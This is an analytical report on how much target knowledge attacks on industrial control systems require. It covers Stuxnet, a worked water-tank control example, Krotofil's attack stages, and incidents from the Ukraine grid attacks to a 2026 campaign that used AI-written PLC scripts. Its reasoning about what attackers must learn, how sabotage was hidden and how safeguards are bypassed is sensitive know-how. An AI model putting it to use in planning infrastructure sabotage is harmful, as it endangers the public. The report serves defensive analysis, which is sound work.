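This attack used fewer facts about Natanz than the older one. It didn't depend on device labels, stage sizes or cascade numbering, and another plant with the same converters running at the same speeds might have passed its checks. The rotor's normal speed was already public, since Khan gave it as 63,000 turns per minute (1,050 per second) in a 2004 confession. But the makes of the converters weren't public. Albright and colleagues couldn't confirm that Natanz had either make, and officials close to the IAEA said the agency didn't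 know which makes the plant used. Albright and colleagues concluded that if Natanz was the target, Stuxnet's developers had information that the inspectors lacked.

Symantec and Langner also disagree about how this attack stayed hidden. Symantec says that the code recorded normal speeds and played them back to the monitoring system. Langner says that only the valve attack used a recording. He says the newer code suspended the PLC's normal program, so the stored speed readings stopped updating and the screens would have kept showing the last normal values. A frozen reading would have raised no suspicion, because centrifuges are supposed to run at a constant speed. The older valve attack needed a recording because gas pressure varies.

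### Sorting the ingredients

The two versions also spread differently. The older one spread only through project files for Siemens' programming software, which people carried on USB sticks or sent each other. The newer one could copy itself across local networks and from USB sticks using four Windows flaws that Microsoft hadn't yet fixed. It also used digital certificates stolen from two companies to look like legitimate driver software.

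| Layer | Attack on the valves | Attack on rotor speed |
|---|---|---|
| General technique | Hiding in files that engineers share, replaying recorded signals | Unpatched Windows flaws, stolen certificates, copying itself across networks |
| Product knowledge | Siemens S7-417 and its programming software, the plant's make of pressure controller | Siemens S7-315 and its programming software, two makes of converter, the strength of an IR-1 rotor |
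| Site knowledge | Device labels, numbering of modules and cascades, six cascades to a PLC | Which makes of converter the plant used and how they were connected |
| Process knowledge | Stage sizes, normal pressures, the exhaust system | The speed at which Iran actually ran its rotors |

Knowledge of centrifuge physics falls into more than one layer. The fact that uranium hexafluoride solidifies under pressure is general science. The dimensions and materials of the IR-1 are product knowledge, because Khan's network spread the design to several countries. Anyone who had those details could calculate the speed that would burst a rotor. Iran's actual running speed was a local choice. An official close to the IAEA said Iran often kept its centrifuges at 1,007 hertz so that fewer would break.

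The certificates are also hard to classify. Nobody could have deduced the secret keys behind them, so somebody had to steal the keys. Symantec thought the thieves probably entered the two companies' premises. The certificates still belong with general technique because they would have worked against almost any Windows computer.

By late September 2010, Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, some 60 percent of them in Iran. Stuxnet's general part spread it to all of these machines, and its checks on PLCs and converters determined where it would act. Langner suspects that the attackers added the self-copying because they had lost the ability to infect the computers of authorised staff directly, or because outside contractors had installed the drives. If so, they used general technique to make up for lost access, but they could not have learned the makes of the converters that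 way.

### Where the facts may have come from

Some of the information was public or later became public. Langner began his work believing that the plant's details were top secret, then found that Iran seemed eager to show them. Official photographs of President Ahmadinejad's visit in 2008 include a control-room screen with a green or grey dot showing the status of each centrifuge. Later television footage shows pressure readings, valve labels and the borders between stages. By the end of 2010, Langner had concluded that one could fully analyse the attack without going near the control cabinets at Natanz.

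That is good evidence of how much an outsider could learn about a secret plant from pictures. However, the 2008 photographs can't have been the source for the valve attack, because its code was already in circulation in November 2007. The 2006 television interview came early enough, but nothing shows that the attackers used it.

The IAEA's reports gave the number of cascades in each module and how many were running, but could not have supplied the details of the control system. Albright and colleagues learned from an official close to the agency that Iran had never let inspectors see the control equipment well enough to identify the exact type of PLC. The agency knew that Iran had bought Siemens controllers of that general type in 2002 or 2003 and had probably diverted them to its nuclear programme. An intelligence service with the same information could have guessed the manufacturer but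 not the labels.

A human source is the obvious explanation for how the attackers knew what the IAEA didn't. The journalists Zetter and Modderkolk (2019) report in *How a Secret Dutch Mole Aided the U.S.-Israeli Stuxnet Cyberattack on Iran* that the CIA and Israel's Mossad asked the Dutch intelligence service for help in 2004. The Dutch had recruited an Iranian engineer, who got into Natanz by posing as a mechanic for a front company. He supplied data that the developers needed and later helped to deliver the code. Bob, in *Secret Dutch mole aided Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuke program*, adds that the Dutch were well placed to know about the centrifuges and the equipment Iran was buying in Europe. The story rests on unnamed intelligence sources.

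Before this story came out, analysts had only the code to go on, which showed that the attackers knew the plant in detail but not how they had learned about it. Symantec suggested in 2011 that an insider, an early version of Stuxnet or some other malicious program might have stolen the plant's design documents, but called this speculation. Langner argued that the valve attack was too detailed for its makers to have relied on network traffic and computer settings alone.

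Design documents still would not have shown how the centrifuges behave when operated improperly. The Hindu's *Israeli desert complex crucial to undermining Iran's nuclear ascent* (2011), which carried New York Times reporting, says that Israel ran centrifuges virtually identical to Iran's at its Dimona nuclear complex and tested the worm there. Globes' *NY Times* summary of the same report quotes an American expert as saying, "To check out the worm, you have to know the machines." The experts who described the tests are again unnamed.

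Langner reached a similar view on technical grounds. He considers the code too complex to have worked without thorough testing, and says the testers must have used a working IR-1 cascade filled with real uranium hexafluoride, because changes of pressure or speed affect empty centrifuges completely differently. His inference gives the press reports some support. The attackers could not have learned from such tests how engineers at Natanz labelled their valves.

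### What the attack achieved

The usual estimate of the damage is about 1,000 centrifuges. It comes from Albright and colleagues, who saw in the IAEA's quarterly reports that Iran had removed and replaced roughly that number in late 2009 or early 2010. This was a little over a tenth of the peak of 8,692 installed. At a failure rate of 10 percent, Iran would have expected to lose about 870 a year, so losing 1,000 within a few months was unusual. Most of the trouble was in one module, where Iran had disconnected 11 of the 18 cascades by February 2010. The New York Times report gave a higher figure of about a fifth of Iran's centrifuges, and Bob put the loss at around 2,000.

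Albright and colleagues went no further than calling Stuxnet a reasonable explanation for the losses. A batch of badly made centrifuges could also explain them, though it's hard to see why such centrifuges would have run for so long before failing. President Ahmadinejad said that software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges, but he didn't name Stuxnet. Langner notes that no outsider knows how many PLCs the code infected.

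The evidence on the valve attack is even weaker. During the plant's first phase of operation, up to 20 percent of its centrifuges crashed. The Institute for Science and International Security calculated a close figure, 18 percent, for an attack in which the feed stage survived, but it concedes that incompetent operation could explain the crashes. The attackers' switch to a different method suggests that they weren't satisfied with the first.

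Analysts also disagree about how much the attacks delayed Iran. Langner estimated two years. Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, called the evidence of any impact "circumstantial and inconclusive" and argued that the 2009 version may have helped Iran on balance. The Cato Institute's *Cyberwar Iran Won't Work Here's Why* points out that Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013. This growth shows that Stuxnet didn't stop the programme, but it doesn't rule out a delay, because the stockpile might have grown faster without the attack. Production rose in the months when the centrifuges were failing, but it stayed far below what they were designed to produce.

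By Langner's count, Iran was running about 4,000 centrifuges in the summer of 2010 and had 5,000 spares in stock. He concludes that destroying every running machine at once would have delayed Iran no longer than the slow campaign did, and that the attackers preferred to wear out the centrifuges while undermining the Iranian engineers' confidence.

### How much of the knowledge served stealth

An attack that destroys industrial equipment may not always need a spy inside the plant and a replica to practise on. Langner says Stuxnet needed the resources of a state for intelligence, infiltration and above all testing, but he estimates that "well over 50%" of its development cost went into hiding the attack. He argues that imitators need not hide theirs, and that some might want to reveal the attack to the victim and claim credit for it.

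His figure is a personal estimate without a breakdown, and he doesn't say whether it includes the spying and the test centrifuges. This matters a good deal because Symantec guessed that five to ten core developers could have written the newer version in about six months, which would cost much less than a hall of working centrifuges. One can still check the idea behind the estimate by asking what each piece of knowledge was for.

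Much of the detail in the valve attack served to keep it secret. The code waited for a steady state so that its recording would look normal, and it monitored the pressure closely to stop in time. Langner says that an attacker who wanted a catastrophe would "simply have to sit and wait" until the gas solidified. This would have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges per PLC, but Iran's engineers would have found the cause fairly easily. The time limits and month-long pauses in the speed attack also make sense mainly as concealment.

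The damage itself required other facts. Even an attacker who didn't mind discovery would have had to know which outputs controlled the centrifuge valves, and that the exhaust valves would undo the attack unless they were kept shut. To attack the rotors, the attacker would have had to know the makes of the converters, or write code for many makes and hope that one matched.

The recorded readings kept the operators calm, but they also went to the automatic alarms. Langner notes that true readings from some of the sensors would have triggered the main feed valves to shut, ending the attack. An imitator at Natanz would therefore have needed more of the deception than Langner's estimate suggests, because a plant's protection system reacts to abnormal readings whether or not the attacker cares about secrecy.

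The third purpose of the checks on the plant's identity was to avoid damage elsewhere. The program infected 100,000 computers, and if it had been less selective it might have wrecked machinery in many countries. An attacker who didn't care about that damage could remove the checks from the speed attack and lose little. The valve attack could not have worked without the labels, because the code also got its addresses from them.

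Of the two attacks, the more detailed one doesn't seem to have done more harm. The speed attack needed less knowledge of Natanz and was less carefully hidden, but there is stronger evidence that it did damage. Langner thinks that Iran's staff could have heard it, since 164 centrifuges or more would have slowed down and sped up together. The comparison is imperfect because the speed attack was in the newer version of Stuxnet, which spread more widely, struck a larger plant and came from people who may have learned from the first attempt.

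The valve attack was also easier to break. Langner says the slightest oversight or change of configuration could have made it useless or crashed it, and a crash might have exposed it. Iran later changed the number of centrifuges in a cascade, from 164 to 174 in some cases, which would have been enough to break the attack.

Langner predicts that imitators will choose easier targets than Natanz, such as power stations, substations and chemical plants, where standard control systems let an engineer use most of their knowledge of one plant at another. The prediction is plausible, but it comes from a paper meant to persuade owners and governments to improve their defences. Stuxnet can't confirm it, because its makers faced a secret plant with improvised equipment and chose to damage it slowly.

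Stuxnet suggests that a determined state can learn the inside of a secret plant in almost complete detail and turn that knowledge into working code. It doesn't show that an attacker needs to know that much, because attackers with the resources to learn everything may collect far more than they use. It also isn't a typical sample of such attacks. Langner thinks the first version might never have been discovered without the noisier second one, so other quiet attacks could be missing from the record.

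In the Stuxnet case, the speed attack comes closest to showing the minimum an attacker must know about a target. The rotor's speed was public, its breaking point followed from its design and material, and Siemens' products were on general sale. The attackers mainly needed to learn from Natanz which controllers and converters the plant had bought and how its engineers had connected them, information that might fit on one page of a purchasing file.

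## Why control of a machine is not control of the process

In Stuxnet's attack on rotor speed, a command had an almost direct physical effect, because each converter did little more than set a motor's speed. In most plants, a single command affects several parts of the process, and other equipment reacts to it. Krotofil (2023) writes in *Security of Cyber Physical Systems* that attackers who have broken into a plant's communications can send any command they like, but the physics of the process and its built-in safety measures may prevent the intended effect. She disputes the common claim that such attackers can do whatever they want.

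To get the effect they want, attackers must understand what a plant's signals mean and how the process will respond to a change. Green, Krotofil and Abbasi coined the term "process comprehension" for this in their 2017 study of a small water system. It combines site knowledge, such as which address belongs to which valve, with process knowledge, such as how fast a tank fills.

### A tank with level control

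Suppose a water tank has straight sides and a floor area of 4 square metres. Customers draw 20 litres a second from the bottom, and a PLC adjusts an inlet valve to hold the level at 2 metres. The tank overflows at 3 metres. The level *h* changes with the balance of the flows:

dh/dt = (q_in − q_out) / A

Here q_in and q_out are the flows in and out, and *A* is the floor area. The PLC measures the level in metres and sets the inflow through its valve, in litres a second, to

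q_valve = 20 + 40 × (2 − h)

At 2 metres, the inflow equals the outflow. If the level is 10 centimetres too high, the PLC cuts the inflow by 4 litres a second. This is proportional control, a simple form of feedback. The most common industrial controllers also include a term that grows while an error persists.

Suppose an intruder changes one number in the PLC's memory and the PLC accepts the change. The change may not affect the water, because the PLC might use that number only for a monthly report. To predict the effect, the intruder would have to know which parts of the program use the number.

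If the changed number is the command to the valve, the program soon overwrites it, because it recalculates the command every scan. Say a scan takes 50 milliseconds and the false command calls for 50 litres a second, 30 more than usual. The tank gains at most 1.5 extra litres before the next scan, which raises the level by less than half a millimetre. A real valve would barely have started to move in that time. If the program read the number as a setting instead of calculating it, it would not overwrite the change.

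Feedback can also cancel a change that lasts. Suppose the change adds 10 litres a second through a second pipe. As the level rises, the PLC closes its own valve further, until the total inflow is back to 20 litres a second, which according to the formula happens at 2.25 metres. The level gets most of the way there in five minutes and then settles 75 centimetres below the rim. A controller with the additional term would bring it back to 2 metres.

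However, the PLC can reduce the flow through its own valve by at most 20 litres a second, so it couldn't cancel an extra inflow of 25. Whether feedback can correct the change therefore depends on how much water the second pipe carries, and the PLC's program may not record that amount.

With 25 extra litres a second, the level keeps rising even after the PLC has fully closed its valve. But the tank may have a float switch, wired separately from the PLC, that shuts both pipes when the water reaches 2.7 metres. The intruder would need to know whether such a switch exists, how high it is and which pipes it shuts. Even an overflow might do no damage if a drain carries the water away.

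In each of these cases, the PLC would confirm that it had stored the new number, but that confirmation is not evidence of any effect on the water. AI agents run into the same problem. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 62 of 240 runs on real PLCs, an agent changed a value linked to the simulated process but did not achieve the lasting effect it was after.

### What an attacker would need to know to flood a tank

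Green, Krotofil and Abbasi began by noting that people had described industrial control systems as both easy and impossible to attack. The systems look easy to attack because many of their devices and protocols lack basic security. But the researchers doubted that an attacker with few resources and only public tools could control a process while evading detection.

Their water system had a PLC and an operator screen for local control, a second controller that reported to a remote monitoring station, and a data historian. The planned attack would flood the second of two tanks with water from the first. To see what this would take, they reviewed the information sources an attacker might use.

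| Source | What it supplied | What it left unclear |
|---|---|---|
| PLC program | How the plant controls the process, including safety functions in the program | What the addresses refer to, if the copy lacks the engineers' comments |
| Configuration of the operator screen | What operators can see and change, the names of signals, how the screen converts raw values | Much of this, if the attacker has only the compiled version, which is slow to decode |
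| Configuration of the historian | Names and addresses of the readings that decision-makers follow | Details of the operators' view and controls |
| Network traffic | Which devices exchange data, how often, and what normal values look like | What each value represents |
| Piping diagram | The design of the process and its equipment, including mechanical parts | Which safeguards are in the PLC's program, and which addresses matter |
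| Manuals and procedures | Limits of components, such as how long a pump can run dry, and how staff respond to problems | How the plant's signals map to its equipment |

No single source was enough, but one could often fill the gaps in another. For example, signal names from the operator screen could explain the bare addresses in a PLC program. The piping diagram showed a second level sensor on the first tank. An intruder who had studied only the PLC would have missed this sensor, because it reported to the remote station without going through the PLC. Water was flowing from the first tank into the second, so the sensor could have alerted the remote staff.

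The researchers worked out two versions of the attack. One interfered with messages on the network, and the other operated inside the PLC, between its program and its electrical connections. The second gave more direct control of the machine and would also have sent false data to the operator screen and the historian. But the attacker would still have needed to know which pump and valve to operate and how they were connected to the PLC. The remote station's sensor would also still have shown the true level.

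Green and colleagues concluded that the mechanics of such an attack are fairly simple but the reconnaissance is not. Without detailed knowledge, they wrote, an attacker is unlikely to achieve more than obvious disruption that operators detect immediately. An attacker could reuse the techniques at another water works but would have to learn that plant's process.

The people who ran this demonstration knew the system well. They didn't measure how long someone unfamiliar with it would take, or whether an attack would fail if one of the sources were missing. The demonstration therefore shows what a careful attacker would want to know, which may be more than an attack requires. As with Stuxnet, much of the information served to hide the attack.

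An experiment that Cary and Cebul describe suggests that an attacker may sometimes need fewer sources. Researchers trained a machine-learning model of a water treatment testbed using only readings stored in its historian. They found 27 ways to make a tank overflow in the model, and further tests showed that the attacks also worked on the real testbed. However, the testbed had no offline mechanical protections, which might have prevented the damage. The model reduced the work of interpreting the readings, but they were still target-specific knowledge that an attacker would have had to steal from that plant.

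### From access to damage

In Assante and Lee's kill chain, developing and tuning an attack is a single step. In her doctoral thesis, Krotofil divides this work into access, discovery, control, damage and cleanup. She based these stages on a list that her collaborator Jason Larsen presented in 2006 without describing each stage.

The access stage is much like an ordinary intrusion. The discovery stage includes mapping the network and collecting documents, but Krotofil considers understanding the process the hardest and slowest part. She gives the example of an attacker who tries to destroy a process by overheating a tank. Without detailed knowledge of the plant, the attacker would probably only set off the emergency shutdown and the pressure relief valves.

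In the control stage, the attacker learns what the actuators do to the process, including their side effects. The attacker can't learn all of this from engineering diagrams. For example, no diagram is detailed enough to predict exactly how long a shock wave takes to travel down a pipe, so the attacker has to measure it in the running plant, where each test may set off an alarm.

The plant may also react unexpectedly. Engineers tune a controller for certain conditions, so one that works well between 140 and 150 degrees may behave erratically at 160 if nobody has tested it there. Control loops affect one another. If an attacker switches off a pump, pressure may build up in a pipe upstream and make the whole process inoperable. A large plant can have thousands of loops, and a disturbance in one section may spread to distant sections.

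Damage is a separate stage because an attacker who can control the process may still not know how to harm it. Krotofil describes a group of engineers who were asked to attack a cookie factory and all proposed variations on adding too much salt. In a real case at a food factory, too much product in the pipes and a failed flushing system clogged the pipes so badly that the company had to replace them.

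Her own test on a water treatment system, with the iTRUST research centre, shows that an attack can work technically without causing the intended damage. The team tried to damage a filter by raising the pressure difference across its membranes. They got past a safeguard in the control program and raised the difference from its normal 12 or 13 kilopascals to about 98. According to the filter's documentation, that wasn't enough to damage the membranes. A real attacker would have had to look for a way to raise the pressure further or choose another target.

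Besides keeping the operators and automatic controls from intervening, the attacker needs to find out whether the attack is working. A plant's sensors measure what its operators need to know, which may not be what the attacker needs to know. Krotofil distinguishes a "technician" answer, such as whether a pressure is rising, from an "engineering" answer, such as how much it is rising. Attacks that depend on engineering answers are harder because they often rely on data unique to the plant and how it is running at the time.

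An intruder in an office network might hide by deleting logs. But investigators will examine a broken machine whatever the logs show, so cleanup means leading them to blame an accident or an operator's mistake.

Krotofil developed her stages mainly through simulations of chemical plants, as a framework for planning and defence. They don't show how often real attackers go through every stage. An attacker who doesn't mind being discovered can skip cleanup, for example, and an attack that works within seconds may not need to keep operators from intervening.

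### How much reconnaissance is enough

Cary and Cebul define process comprehension more strictly than Green and colleagues did, as a nearly complete understanding of the industrial system. They argue that an attacker can reach it only by devoting substantial resources to reconnaissance. This is their main reason for thinking that precise attacks will remain limited to a few capable groups.

However, they also describe how attackers with less knowledge can write software that combines what they already know with automatic searches and guesses about the rest. In the malware behind a short blackout in Kyiv in 2016, some modules used information from an attack the year before, while others guessed the names of devices on the network. Green, Knowles and colleagues say that the malware manipulated every variable it found without any understanding of the underlying process.

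These accounts are compatible. The attackers had to know the network well enough to put the search modules in the right places, but they didn't need to know what each device did for the grid. The software did some of the reconnaissance during the attack that they would otherwise have done beforehand, and they did without much of the process knowledge.

According to Cary and Cebul, attackers who design an attack to work at many sites are less certain of its effect. They expect that such attacks may be limited to disruption.

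### Stopping a process is easier than steering it

Many attackers would be satisfied with disruption. Cary and Cebul accept that ransomware or a program that wipes computers may need only access to the network. In the ICS Village conference talk *Mission Kill*, the security analyst Joe Slowik separates such indiscriminate attacks from "process targeting", in which attackers choose a particular part of an industrial process. He says indiscriminate attacks make up most of the known cases that affected industry. If so, most attackers have managed without much process comprehension.

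Stopping a process is easier partly because engineers add safety systems to plants. A process runs normally only while many conditions hold, and these systems shut it down when certain ones fail. The tank's float switch would hinder an intruder who wanted to cause a flood, but setting it off would help one who wanted to cut off the customers' water. With both pipes shut at 2.7 metres, the tank would run dry in nine minutes unless someone reset the switch.

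The simulations in *Identifying Near-Optimal Single-Shot Attacks on ICSs with Limited Process Knowledge* support this objection. The researchers tested whether an attacker with only an abstract diagram of a chemical plant could pick a sensor whose false readings would quickly force a shutdown. They ran 748 simulations on two designs for the plant's controls, covering about two and a half years of simulated operation.

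On the first design, the diagram pointed to one of 16 sensors. In the basic test, falsifying that sensor shut the plant down in about 11 minutes, compared with 6 minutes for the best choice. Even a random choice would have worked for 15 of the 16 sensors, taking 2.7 hours on average.

The second design gave mixed results. The diagram pointed to three of ten sensors, and in the basic test two of them were among the three fastest. With another type of false reading, only one of them was, which is hardly better than chance. Still, all three always led to a shutdown, while three of the other sensors never did.

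These results suggest that an attacker does not always need detailed process knowledge. But the attacker in the simulations had a diagram of that plant's control loops and could already falsify any sensor. In a real plant, the attacker would first have to find the sensor's signal on the network, which takes site knowledge. The simulations also counted any shutdown as a success, even if it damaged no equipment.

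Attackers need to understand the process to produce a chosen physical effect, especially lasting damage or a change that operators overlook. They can stop a plant with much less knowledge, sometimes only enough about the site to reach the right computers. Some goals fall in between, such as degrading the process. Krotofil notes that this is easier than damaging it, and therefore considers such attacks a higher risk.

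How much an attacker needs to know also depends on the plant's protections. If the tank had no float switch, an extra 25 litres a second could make it overflow even if the intruder didn't know its size.

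## Which attacks need knowledge of the target

Since Stuxnet, attackers have disrupted power grids, a heating company, wind farms and a refinery's safety system. Some of them wanted to hit a particular victim, or chosen target. Natanz was also a chosen target, because wrecking another country's centrifuges would not have helped Stuxnet's makers. Other victims are opportunistic targets, which an attacker hits because they are easy to reach. The difference matters because an attacker who gets stuck at an opportunistic target can try the next one.

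### Three attacks on Ukraine's power grid

On 23 December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 people in western Ukraine for up to six hours. Maschmeyer's *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) dates the start of the operation to May 2014, when a group called Sandworm sent malicious emails to energy company staff. Western governments attribute Sandworm to Russia's military intelligence service. The emails came from a Portuguese university's server and contained general information about Ukraine's railways. Someone opened one even though the attackers had hardly tailored them to the recipients.

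The hackers then needed five months to reach the systems that control the grid, and fourteen more to learn how to operate them. They learned partly from the operators' screens, which show the process as a diagram. On the day of the attack, they disconnected about 30 substations by hand, flooded the companies' support lines with calls and later wiped computers to slow the recovery. Staff restored power by switching the old equipment to manual control. All the affected companies had discovered the intrusion months earlier but had not acted on it.

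Most of the individual steps would have worked against many companies, except operating the grid controls, which the attackers learned to do from inside the network.

A year later, Sandworm caused the short blackout in Kyiv with Industroyer, software that could send commands to a substation's equipment automatically. McFail, Hanna and Rebori-Carretero (2021), in *Detection Engineering in Industrial Control Systems*, separate what its modules did to collect information from what they did to cause harm. The modules differed in how much their users had to know in advance:

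- One module collected nothing itself. It relied on a file that listed the connections and data addresses of the substation's equipment.
- Another also needed such a file, but in one mode it could try a range of data addresses and keep those that gave a valid response.
- A third could work without a file. It searched the network for suitable devices, asked each for its list of variables and picked out the ones that controlled circuit breakers.

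The third module could do this because an international standard sets the name for a breaker control. Knowledge of the product therefore replaced some knowledge of the site. McFail and colleagues found no public account of how the attackers got the information for the files.

The outage removed about 203 megawatts of supply in the middle of the night, but staff restored power within 75 minutes. The hackers also tried to disable protective relays, the devices that disconnect grid equipment before a fault damages it. This might have caused lasting damage, but it failed. According to Maschmeyer, the hackers overlooked that the protocol reversed network addresses, so they entered the wrong ones and the messages made no sense. They lacked knowledge of the product rather than of anything specific to Kyiv, which shows that an attacker who knows the target well can still fail for lack of knowledge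 that a manual or a test on similar equipment could have supplied.

Maschmeyer puts the preparation at 19 months for the first attack and 31 for the second. He counts both from May 2014, so the second figure includes the first, and the later attack took only twelve months more. Both figures also include any time the hackers spent waiting or on other work, so they are better read as upper limits on the time the attacks required.

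In April 2022, Sandworm tried again with Industroyer2, a smaller program that used only one protocol. Its makers wrote the addresses of the target equipment into the program, so they would have had to rebuild it to attack another target. Ukrainian authorities said they stopped the attack before it cut off any power.

### A safety system, a toolkit and a heating company

The 2017 attack on an oil and gas company in the Middle East used software, which analysts call Triton or Trisis, that was written for one model of safety controller. While the attackers were reprogramming these controllers, some of the controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down, which led investigators to the software.

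Dragos, an industrial security company, groups Triton with Stuxnet and the 2016 attack in Ukraine. In its view, all three were meant to undermine the integrity of a process, with effects far greater than stopping it. To do that with Triton, the attackers would have had to disable the safety system and also drive the process into a dangerous state, which takes knowledge of the process. They stopped the plant by accident, and nobody outside the group knows whether they had that knowledge.

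In April 2022, US agencies and security companies disclosed Pipedream, a toolkit for attacking controllers from several manufacturers. They found it before any known use against a plant. Its makers had evidently put a lot of work into learning about these controllers, which they could do without choosing a victim. An attacker using it would still have had to find the controllers at a particular site and decide what to do with them.

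A much simpler program, FrostyGoop, was used in an attack on a heating company in Lviv in January 2024. More than 600 apartment buildings lost heating for almost two days in freezing weather. The program used Modbus, an open protocol common in industry, and the attackers supplied the addresses of the company's controllers separately. The attack required this small amount of site knowledge and access to the company's network, but not a detailed model of the heating system.

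### One campaign, four kinds of victim

In the attacks in Poland on 29 December 2025, a single group appears to have prepared very differently for different victims. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) describes the campaign as the first purely destructive cyberattack on the country's energy sector.

At the 30 or more wind and solar farms, the attackers relied heavily on default passwords. CERT Polska thinks they automated at least part of the work, because they damaged devices in order of network address and gave up on a network segment after one failure. At most of the farms, they loaded corrupted software onto the controllers that connect a farm to the grid operator. Its version number didn't match the software at any of the farms, so the attackers had probably obtained it elsewhere and prepared it once for many sites.

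The attackers did some reconnaissance, such as scanning the network on Christmas Day at every farm that had one particular make of controller. But little published evidence suggests that they studied how any farm worked. The grid operators lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the turbines and solar panels kept generating. CERT Polska believes the attackers had enough access to interrupt generation too, though losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the Polish grid.

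The attackers gave far more attention to the larger of the two heat and power plants, which serves nearly half a million customers. Over several months, they took screenshots, looked for machines whose names suggested control systems, and stole the database of staff passwords. But the attack itself used a program that destroys files on almost any Windows computer. Security software stopped the program after it had started on more than 100 machines. The attackers needed to know the office network to distribute the program, but the published evidence does not show that they used what they had learned about the control systems.

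At the smaller plant, which supplies heat to 50,000 residents, the attackers did reach the physical process. They may not have set out to attack the plant. CERT Polska traced them from a wind farm into a private mobile data network that a grid operator used to communicate with its sites. A configuration error let any device on that network contact any other. The attackers searched the network and found a controller at the plant that still had its default password.

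Once inside, the attackers tried to log in to the plant's firewall with a username linked to a company that installs equipment at renewable energy farms. This looks like a guess carried over from earlier victims. But their scan began at the main control system's address, which suggests they already knew something about the plant.

After about a week of reconnaissance, the attackers stopped PLCs and locked them with a password, which shut down the steam turbine and the water treatment system. Stopping a PLC is a standard function, so the attackers had to find the right devices but didn't need to understand the turbine. They also disabled ten pieces of network equipment using the same steps as at the farms, almost certainly with an automated tool. Staff reset the PLCs and reloaded the control programs from backups, and customers didn't lose heat or electricity.

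The staff at first blamed a contractor's engineers, because maintenance was under way that day, and reported the shutdown only for information. Stuxnet's makers needed recorded sensor readings to make their sabotage look like ordinary trouble. In this case, the maintenance happened to disguise the sabotage for a few hours, and CERT Polska does not suggest that the attackers planned this.

CERT Polska describes the fourth kind of victim, a manufacturing company with no connection to the others, as an opportunistic target. A language model had probably written one function in the script that destroyed the company's files. The function overwrote only part of each file, apparently to save time, but this was considerably slower than overwriting the whole file. The model seems to have contributed general technique.

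### AI-written scripts and exposed controllers

AI may have contributed more to another recent campaign. On 19 August 2026, the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA warned in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (AA26-231A) that unknown attackers were probing Siemens PLCs at American factories, power companies, waterworks and other sites. The attackers use search services that catalogue devices on the internet to find PLCs that are exposed or have only default or minimal protection. They then connect with scripts that an AI model wrote from public information to look like ordinary monitoring software.

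The agencies think AI greatly reduces the expertise and time needed to write such tools. In this report's terms, AI supplies general technique and product knowledge, but it can't supply facts about a particular site in the same way. The agencies believe the attackers are reading the PLCs' memory to understand each site and prepare for later disruption. The agencies say such access could have effects ranging from lost production to damaged equipment, but they report no case in which it has.

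*NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools* (Greig, 2026) quotes Brian Proctor, head of a company that tests the security of industrial networks. Proctor calls the reported activity the first half of an attack and says "the second half is cheap once the first half is done". This is hard to reconcile with Krotofil's account, in which understanding and controlling the process takes most of the effort. They can both be right, because the effort depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker with write access to a PLC may be able to stop it quickly, as in Poland, but flooding a particular tank takes much more work.

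It isn't clear whether the attackers chose these targets. Their search for exposed devices suggests they take what they find, but the agencies also refer to targeted sectors and facilities. An attacker can do both, by breaking into many organisations and then choosing which to exploit. *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"* (Healey, 2022) reports that the Russian spies who broke into the software company SolarWinds gained access to 18,000 organisations and exploited just over a hundred of them.

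### Serious harm to victims nobody studied

Sandworm's most damaging operation relied least on knowledge of its victims. In 2017, the group broke into the Ukrainian company behind M.E.Doc, a popular accounting program, and hid malicious code in its automatic updates. The code, NotPetya, spread between computers and destroyed their data while displaying a fake ransom demand. One expert who helped with the recovery estimated that it disabled 500,000 computers in Ukraine. According to Maschmeyer, the operation took only six months to prepare and cost Ukraine about 0.5 percent of its economic output that year.

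The NotPetya attackers had to know one small software company well enough to get into its update server, which nobody had updated for four years. They also had to know that many Ukrainian businesses used the company's product. They could not have known the victims' networks and didn't need to, but as a result they couldn't control where NotPetya spread. It reached organisations in 65 countries, including the Russian state oil company Rosneft.

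Criminals have caused comparable trouble with even less interest in their victims. The WannaCry ransomware disrupted hospitals in 2017. In 2021, ransomware struck the office computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the US East Coast. The company shut down the pipeline as a precaution, and filling stations ran out of fuel, although the attackers had sent no commands to the pipeline's controllers.

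Nye, Kollars and colleagues (2018) discuss another example in *Roundtable 10-6*. In October 2016, someone used tens of thousands of hijacked video recorders, cameras and similar devices to flood Dyn, a company that routes internet traffic, and thousands of companies in Europe and the United States lost service. The political scientist Nina Kollars points out that the software, Mirai, was crude and apparently grew out of a feud over customers who played Minecraft.

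### The pattern across the cases

The table compares the cases. "Mixed" means the attackers chose a country or sector, or chose among victims they could already reach.

| Attack | Choice of target | Knowledge of the target | What would work elsewhere | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine grid, 2015 | Chosen | How to operate the companies' grid controls | Malicious emails, wiping, flooding phone lines | Blackout of up to six hours |
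| Ukraine grid, 2016 | Chosen | Equipment addresses, partly collected live | Modules for standard protocols | Blackout of 75 minutes, relay attack failed |
| Triton, 2017 | Chosen | Which safety controllers the plant used | Software for that model | Accidental shutdown |
| Industroyer2, 2022 | Chosen | Equipment addresses | One standard protocol | Stopped in time |
| Pipedream, 2022 | Unknown | None known | Tools for several makes of controller | No known use |
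| FrostyGoop, 2024 | Chosen | Controller addresses | An open protocol | Almost two days without heating |
| Polish farms, 2025 | Mixed | Little | Default passwords, corrupted software | Loss of remote control |
| Large Polish plant, 2025 | Chosen | Months of reconnaissance | File-wiping program | Security software blocked it |
| Small Polish plant, 2025 | Possibly opportunistic | About a week of reconnaissance | Stopping and locking PLCs | Short turbine shutdown |
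| Siemens PLCs, 2026 | Mixed or unclear | Collected after access | AI-written scripts | No reported damage |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Mixed | One software supplier | Self-spreading code | Mass loss of data |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Probably opportunistic | Access to the office network | Ransomware | Company closed its pipeline |

Attackers presumably need more knowledge of the target when they want a more precise, secret or physically damaging effect, and less when they are willing to accept more victims. The cases support some of these expectations better than others.

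The number of acceptable victims has the clearest effect, and simple probability explains why. Suppose a tool that uses no site knowledge works at a share *p* of sites, and that success at one site doesn't depend on success at another. An attacker who tries *n* sites then succeeds at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

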